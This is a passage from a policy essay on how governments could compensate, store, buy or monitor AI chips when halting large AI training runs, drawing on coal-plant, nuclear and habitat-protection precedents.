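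The reserve did much less as an emergency backup at first. By February 2021 nobody had called on it, although it had cost between €250 million and €300 million in 2019 alone. After Russia cut gas supplies, five of the units, with a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, returned to the market in October 2022 (SMARD's *Coal power stations return to electricity market* (2022)). Three of them had been due to close for good that autumn. The economy ministry initially allowed the five to stay in the market until June 2023, according to BMWK (2022).

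Paid storage would likewise let a government stop the danger from AI chips now, wait for better monitoring and then switch the chips back on. The monthly payment would be the profit the owner gives up plus any continuing costs, such as rent for the building. Without those costs, the monthly payment in the example is $1,000 per chip, or $100 million for the laboratory.

Unlike a power plant, a chip quickly loses economic value in storage. Neurath C, one of the German units that returned to service, dates from 1973, and a few idle years made little difference to what it could do. After four idle years, the laboratory's chips would have only two years of economic life left, and the cloud company's chips would already have been worthless for two years. Paying for a flat four years, as Germany did, would give the cloud company nearly twice what it should receive, so payments for chips should stop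 when their economic life ends.

If the chips are stored for one year and then return to monitored inference, the laboratory loses $2.7 billion, including lost training income. The government could get the same result by buying the chips for $5.7 billion today and selling them a year later for $3.3 billion, the value of their inference income at that point. The sale is worth $3.0 billion in today's money, so the net cost is also $2.7 billion, but the government would take on the risk that rents fall during the year, which the owner keeps under storage.

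Buying the chips has one clear advantage over storing them, which is that the government can destroy what it buys. A country that left the agreement could have stored chips running again within days.

### A purchase price that falls every month

Germany's hard-coal auctions rewarded early closure with a maximum bid that fell over time. A government could do something similar for chips by publishing a price for each model and lowering it every month until a compulsory deadline.

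The price offered for a chip has to fall fast enough to make waiting unprofitable. A cloud company that waits a month before selling earns another $1,000 per chip but loses about $150 in interest by getting its money later, so it will wait unless the price drops by more than $850. The chip's remaining value also falls by $850 a month, so an offer that only tracks that value gives the owner no reason to sell sooner.

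If the government starts at 10% above the remaining value and cuts the price by $2,000 a month, all three owners should sell within the first 30 days. The cloud company would get $121 million in today's money for chips that would have earned it another $106 million. This schedule is tolerable for a mid-sized cluster that inspectors can't easily monitor. It is a very bad choice for the laboratory, because the government would pay $6.2 billion and still allow 3 million chip-days of use, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP.

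The university could move its chips to a monitored site instead of selling them, with a grant of $3,000 per chip that falls by $100 a month. The grant costs at most $192,000, compared with $2.9 million for buying the cluster. Postponing the move saves the university only about $20 per chip each month, so even a small monthly cut in the grant makes it worth moving early. In fairness to the university, the cuts should begin only when a monitored site has room.

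Price offers work best on owners who see their chips as an ordinary investment. Someone who plans to train a forbidden model values the chips above their market price and will turn down any reasonable offer. The offers still help, because each cluster whose owner accepts is one fewer for inspectors to look for.

Owners can also restart what the state has paid them to close if nobody dismantles it. Green Planet Energy's *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023) lists the Mehrum hard-coal plant among the winners of Germany's second auction. The plant had to stop selling coal power in December 2021 but returned to the market temporarily the following August. The government wanted that plant back, but a buyer of chips who is worried about secret training should collect them or watch their destruction before paying.

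### The designs side by side

The table gives each owner's loss before any payment and the top-up payment from the state, both in today's money. It assumes the government wants to compensate every owner in full. Courts might not require that for a ban on training, which probably counts as regulation.

| Design and cluster | Owner's loss | Top-up payment | Unmonitored chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
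| **Shut down and buy today** | | | |
| Laboratory, 100,000 chips | $5,718 million | $5,718 million | 0 |
| Cloud company, 5,000 chips | $111 million | $111 million | 0 |
| University, 64 chips | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | 0 |
| **One date: shut down after a year** | | | |
| Laboratory | $4,565 million | $4,565 million | 36.5 million |
| Cloud company | $53 million | $53 million | 1.8 million |
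| University | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | 23,400 |
| **Stop large training, monitor on the draft's schedule** | | | |
| Laboratory | $1,906 million | $1,906 million | 100,000 |
| Cloud company | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| University | $0.16 million | $0.16 million | 46,700 |
| **Store for a year, then monitored inference** | | | |
| Laboratory | $2,675 million | $2,675 million | 0 |
| Cloud company | $58 million | $58 million | 0 |
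| University | $0.87 million | $0.87 million | 0 |
| **Falling purchase price, sale on day 30** | | | |
| Laboratory | $5,620 million | $6,249 million | 3 million |
| Cloud company | $106 million | $121 million | 150,000 |
| University | $2.6 million | $2.9 million | 1,900 |

Monitored inference is the cheapest design for every owner. Its risk is also close to that of a shutdown, since 100,000 chip-days provides less than a tenth of the compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The zeros for purchase and storage make those designs look safer than they are, because an order to switch off doesn't help inspectors find a cluster sooner. A university that ignored the order could keep running its chips until somebody came to check.

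In the laboratory's case, storage costs $769 million more than monitored inference. That may be worth it to a government that really doubts the monitoring, since nobody has to trust it for that year. For the cloud company, a year of storage costs more than half of what its chips are worth, so the government might as well buy them if it expects the wait to be much longer.

The laboratory's $1.9 billion is the only large sum left under monitored inference, and longer notice would barely reduce it. To stop frontier training quickly, a government has to either pay that sum or persuade the courts and the laboratory that the government owes nothing.

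### An order for the decisions

Negotiators could settle the treatment of each cluster by asking these questions in order:

1. **Does the cluster do large training runs?** If so, decide on the date for stopping them separately from everything else, using the break-even test. Inference doesn't have to stop on the same day.
2. **Can inspectors monitor the chips where they are?** If they can, leave the chips there and let inference continue. Set the monitoring deadline by dividing a fixed budget of chip-days by the number of chips the owner controls.
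3. **If the site is unsuitable, is it worth moving the chips?** At $3,000 a move and $1,000 a month in profit, a chip needs more than three months of economic life left. Offer a moving grant that shrinks over time, and buy or exempt chips that are too old to move.
4. **If ordinary monitoring isn't good enough, will the owner accept full access?** An owner who agrees can keep selling inference. One who refuses has to switch off.
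5. **If the chips must be off, will monitoring be ready before they wear out?** Store them for a monthly payment if it will, and buy them if it won't. Chips that a government would never want to see running again should be bought and destroyed at the start.
6. **How much has the owner still lost?** Subtract what the chips earned during any notice period and what they can still earn under monitoring. The rest is the top-up payment, if the government has promised one or a court requires it.

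## What owners and governments do before the deadline

A schedule that looks sensible when it is announced can still fail, because everyone affected has time to react to it. Owners may use their equipment more heavily, buy more of it or hide it, and the government may change the date.

### Using it while it is still legal

An oil company can sell a barrel this year or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If it expects a future limit on oil use, it may never be able to sell some of the barrels it was saving, so it sells more now. That lowers today's price, and people burn more oil. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this reaction the "green paradox" in *Public Policies against Global Warming* (2008). He argued there and again in *The Green Paradox* (2015) that policies meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels could speed up global warming.

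Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested this with the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. In 2009 and 2010, traders could bet on whether it would pass. On days when the bill's chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell, and it fell most for the most distant delivery dates. Oil stocks also shrank, although a temporary fall in price usually makes traders store more. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2%. The bill never became law, so they inferred this figure from prices.

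Most of this effect disappears for chips because unused chip time can't be saved and sold later, as oil left in the ground can. Owners therefore already have a strong incentive to keep their chips busy, whether or not a deadline is coming. Even if they found enough customers to raise use from the 70% that Zeoli assumes to 100%, they would get only 43% more work out of the same chips.

An owner of AI chips can store a trained model. The draft agreement would let people keep running existing models, so a model finished the day before a training ban could earn money for as long as the agreement lasted, and no competitor could lawfully train a better one. Owners would therefore probably rush to switch chips from inference to training before the ban.

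The laboratory from the previous section has 100,000 chips and gets a third of its profit from large training runs. If those runs also use a third of its chip time, it can do three or four runs of 10^26 FLOP in the 120 days before a training ban by carrying on as usual, or ten by switching every chip to training. The extra runs would cost it about $263 million in lost inference income, or a little under $40 million each. In practice, a laboratory would run short of researchers and good ideas before it finished ten runs, and it would have customers to keep. But even one extra model could easily be worth $263 million.

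American landowners have similarly cut trees early to avoid restrictions. The Endangered Species Act bans damage to an endangered animal's habitat, but it restricts a private forest only if the animal lives there. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines and can travel up to 15 miles to find them. Hosting one colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber, so it could pay to cut the trees before any woodpeckers arrived.

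Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, compared about 1,200 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners with many woodpeckers nearby were about seven percentage points more likely to cut than owners with none, and they cut trees that were 2.5 to 3.3 years younger. Lueck and Michael suspect that most owners changed nothing and a few cut decades early. The lost forest could have housed 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. They also mention a faster rush in 1999, when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands and landowners drained 15 to 20 times their usual yearly amount within a few months.

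In a follow-up with data from the 1990s, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting. By then the government had halved the area owners had to protect for each woodpecker colony. In 1995 it also began promising no further restrictions to owners who looked after the woodpeckers they already had. The timing suggests these changes helped, although other things may have changed too.

For chips, the warning sign is a laboratory moving computing power from customers to training. Anthropic's proposal to publish how it divides its computing power would reveal this shift. Rising prices or tighter usage limits for customers would be less precise evidence. The best remedy is to stop large training runs on the day of the announcement and allow a notice period only for other uses.

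If that is politically impossible, the government could allow inference after the deadline only on models that existed when it made the announcement. Developers would have to give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each finished model at the start of the notice period. Barnett mentions checking that chips run only approved models as one way to monitor inference, so enforcing this rule would use some of the same tools. A developer could still train a new model during the notice period, but would have much less reason to, because it could earn money from the model only until the deadline.

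### Buying more after the announcement

A notice period for a growing industry covers much more equipment at the end than at the beginning. If capacity grows by a fraction g each year and nobody retires anything, the share of the final capacity that owners bought after the announcement is:

share bought later = 1 − 1 / (1 + g)^T

With growth of 50% a year and two years of notice, that is 1 − 1/2.25, or 56%.

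| Notice period | Growth 25% a year | Growth 50% a year | Growth 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 7% | 12% | 20% |
| 1 year | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 years | 36% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 years | 49% | 70% | 88% |

These growth rates are illustrations, and retirements of old chips would raise the shares further. At 50% a year, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would become 45 million in two years. This growth would also increase the danger. If owners kept the same chips, the second year of notice would allow six times as much training as the first, as estimated earlier. With 50% more chips, it would allow nine times as much.

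Compensating everybody would also be expensive. Suppose each existing chip has a remaining value of $50,000 and four years left, and each new chip earns the same profit for four years. After two years of notice, the top-up payments for a complete closure would be about $460 billion for the existing chips. Including chips bought after the announcement would add more than $800 billion, because they would still be nearly new at the deadline.

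Some evidence suggests that companies invest ahead of expected regulation. In *Financing and the Green Paradox*, Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues (2024) argue that polluting companies borrow and build early because they expect loans to become more expensive once the rules arrive. They found that after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, the investment rate of high-emission American companies fell by 1.1 percentage points relative to other companies. They interpret this as a sign that the companies had invested early, but it could also mean that polluting projects had become less attractive.

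The test with the Waxman-Markey bill is more convincing. The bill promised free emission permits to manufacturers whose energy use was above a cutoff. Manufacturers below the cutoff, who would have had to pay for permits, invested more in early 2010, just after the months when the bill seemed most likely to pass.

Albuquerque and colleagues also describe how a rush to build can reinforce itself. Companies build early because they expect regulation, and seeing them build makes the regulator more likely to act. A burst of chip orders could similarly alarm a government into bringing its deadline forward.

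Refusing to compensate owners for later purchases would stop only some of the buying. Zeoli's H100 earned back its $40,000 price in about 17 months, so a buyer who expected the same profits could buy a chip up to seven months into a two-year notice period and still break even before the closure. At the lower prices in five-year contracts, a data center takes three to five years to pay for itself, so a buyer who expected those prices would stop at once. Under consolidation, owners would also keep buying chips for inference, which the agreement allows.

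A government worried about the total amount of computing power therefore also needs to control new purchases. It could freeze them for the length of the notice period or allow deliveries only to monitored facilities. This should be easier than controlling chips already in use because, as Barnett points out, a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. A complete freeze would also give the owners of existing chips a windfall. The warning signs are unusually large orders, requests for faster delivery and buyers with nowhere to install what they order.

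### Whether buyers should expect compensation

Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro made the classic argument against compensation in *The Taking of Land* (1984). They imagined an owner deciding how much to build on land that the government might later need. If the owner expects compensation for the building's full value, the risk of losing it doesn't affect the decision, and the owner builds too much.

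The chip from the earlier examples earns $10,000 a year for four years, which is worth $34,200. Suppose it costs $25,000 and the government will close everything in a year. By then the chip will have earned only $9,600, so a buyer who expects no compensation won't buy it. A buyer who expects a full top-up of $24,600 will buy it and make a $9,200 profit. The country will have used $25,000 worth of resources to get $9,600 worth of computing, and taxpayers will cover the difference and the buyer's profit.

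Louis Kaplow extended the argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He saw little difference between the risk that a government changes the law and the risk that a competitor invents something better. Investors who bear both risks will account for both, and they can diversify or buy insurance if they dislike the risk. He applied the same reasoning to delays and exemptions. A chip buyer guaranteed two years' notice is sure of earning $18,500 of the $25,000 price, however dangerous the chip turns out to be. Guaranteed notice therefore also encourages overinvestment, and more so for chips than for power plants because it covers a larger share of their value.

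One reply is that governments also respond to what they have to pay. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro recognized that their conclusion changes if a government ignores costs that fall on others. A government that pays no compensation may shut down equipment that is worth more than the harm it does.

Owners who expect no compensation also lobby against restrictions. Barnett expects AI companies to do this, as they already do against milder regulation, and a company that stands to lose billions has a strong incentive to lobby. The legal scholar Frank Michelman argued in 1967 that people who see others lose property without payment become demoralized and less willing to invest, even if their own property is safe. Alberta's advisers had this in mind when they recommended paying the coal companies whose successors were supposed to build new plants. Landowners who would be paid for their timber could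 leave it standing, and according to Lueck and Michael, economists and legal scholars blame the rush to cut trees on the lack of compensation.

The overinvestment argument is strongest for chips bought after the announcement, when the buyer can still avoid the loss by not buying. It is weaker for chips bought earlier, because the decision to buy can no longer change, and the state gains much more from the owners' cooperation. The reasonable compromise is to promise top-ups only for chips that owners held on a fixed date. American zoning authorities make a similar distinction.

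Choosing the cutoff date for compensation is difficult because negotiations between the United States and China would be in the news for months before any announcement, and some owners would buy chips during those months in the hope of payment. Governments could avoid this by announcing the cutoff when they start to negotiate. An earlier, secret date would exclude more purchases but also penalize owners who had no warning.

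### Chips that disappear during the notice period

Scher and colleagues concede that staged deadlines give states more opportunities to hide chips. Barnett worries that states expecting a worldwide ban might start even earlier, stockpiling chips so that they can keep some unmonitored AI after the ban takes effect. They may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centers.

Most commercial owners have little to gain from hiding chips, because they would give up the chance to sell inference openly or qualify for a top-up. Those who did hide chips would mostly want them for forbidden training, so even a small missing share matters. One percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days if they were all in one place. They would be much less useful scattered in small clusters, although Barnett notes that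 laboratories and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train models across separate sites.

The clearest warning sign is a gap between the number of chips manufacturers have sold and the number owners have declared. Some of the gap will be innocent, because chips break and companies keep poor records. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because they may have no formal records. Even an honest government has to convince its rivals that it isn't hiding anything.

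Governments can reduce the problem by counting chips before they announce restrictions. Barnett recommends that they identify existing stockpiles, require companies to report their hardware and protect employees who report violations. He also wants new chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that confirm their location. To slow the spread of small clusters, he recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing from large data centers.

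Owners may fear that registering their chips will bring restrictions, just as landowners may fear that reporting woodpeckers will. A government could promise owners something in return for registering, which seems to have worked with the woodpeckers in North Carolina. For example, it could pay top-ups only for chips registered by an early date and guarantee that registered small clusters won't face stricter rules later. Such promises would do little to persuade a state that wants a secret stockpile. Other governments would have to rely on inspections and intelligence to find one, and a longer notice period would give the state more time to prepare.

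### Governments that change the date

A government that postpones a closure deadline can face new compensation claims if it later reverses the decision. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government gave Germany's nuclear reactors an average of 12 more years than the 2002 law had allowed, but it abandoned the extension a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state could take back most of the extra years without payment, but that it owed the companies for investments they had made because of the extension.

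Belgium's nuclear exit law lasted 22 years. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that parliament first let two of the seven reactors run for ten more years, then repealed the law by a large majority in May 2025. The government had already negotiated an extension to 2035 for the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The repeal came too late to prevent most of the closures, as three reactors had already shut down and two more followed later in 2025.

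The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven nuclear reactors, including the five that have closed, from their owner, the French company Engie. The two sides missed target dates in October and November and now aim for 12 December 2026, but they still disagree about the price. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to force a takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

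The US government has overridden an owner's chosen closing date. Consumers Energy planned to shut its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on 31 May 2025, and state regulators had approved the plan. Days before that date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available, using a law meant for wars and electricity emergencies. It has renewed the order every few months since.

In September 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit set aside one of the orders. Its ruling, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), limits the emergency power to serious shortages that need immediate federal action and leaves long-term planning to the states. The Department of Energy asked the full court to rehear the case and issued a seventh order on 13 November. The new order runs until 12 February 2027, according to the department's *Energy Secretary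 Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026).

Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, or about $565,000 a day, and wants electricity customers to cover it. The Energy Department says the plant has helped prevent blackouts. Daly (2026) reports in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that environmental groups say there is no evidence it was needed for that. Similar orders have kept fossil fuel plants open in five other states.

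Owners who expect a reversal behave as if somebody had promised them compensation. Two years before the closure, a buyer of the $25,000 chip in the earlier example earns $18,500 if the date holds and $34,200 if the government abandons it. Buying therefore makes sense if the buyer sees at least a 41% chance that the government will abandon the date. A record of postponing deadlines would lead to more purchases during the notice period, and the owners of the new chips would then lobby for another postponement.

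Loans and contracts show early whether people expect the deadline to hold. If banks keep making five-year loans against chips when the deadline is two years away, they probably expect a delay. A prediction market like the one for the Waxman-Markey bill could measure the same doubt every day. Lack of preparation is another bad sign, as when a government announces consolidation but builds no monitored sites.

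Assets that age quickly can be retired on shorter notice, which leaves less time for a reversal. If the chance of a reversal is 5% in any year, the chance of one during a ten-year notice period is 40%, compared with 5% for a one-year period. A notice period of a year or two can also fit inside one government's term. But the training limits would have to stay in force long after the notice period, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law even though three of its seven reactors had already closed.

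The announcement should specify what could move the date earlier or later, who would decide and who would pay. A change is sometimes justified: Belgium had good reasons to reconsider its energy supply in 2022, and a government might learn that AI is safer or more dangerous than it thought. An international agreement could also require both main powers to approve any delay, making it harder for either to give in to its own companies.

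### What cash makes harder to undo

Paying an owner to close a plant doesn't make the closure permanent if the equipment still works. Germany paid owners to close coal units and later brought some of them back. Belgium can consider restarting closed reactors only because nobody has finished dismantling them, and the government has now halted that work, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft*.

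If a government buys chips and destroys them, its successor can't switch them back on. It would have to order replacements, and the wait would depend on how fast factories could make them. If the world's stock of chips is growing 50% a year, factories make half as many chips in a year as already exist, so they could replace the whole stock in about two years without increasing production. Destroying chips without capping production therefore causes a fairly short delay.

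It also destroys useful computing, and the government can't recover the money if it was wrong. Paying in installments is a compromise for chips that the owner keeps. The state would pay the top-up over several years and stop if the owner went back to forbidden training, and the contract could require the owner to return earlier payments, as Alberta's does. This gives the owner a reason to keep to the deadline, but a later government that wanted the training to resume could waive the repayment.
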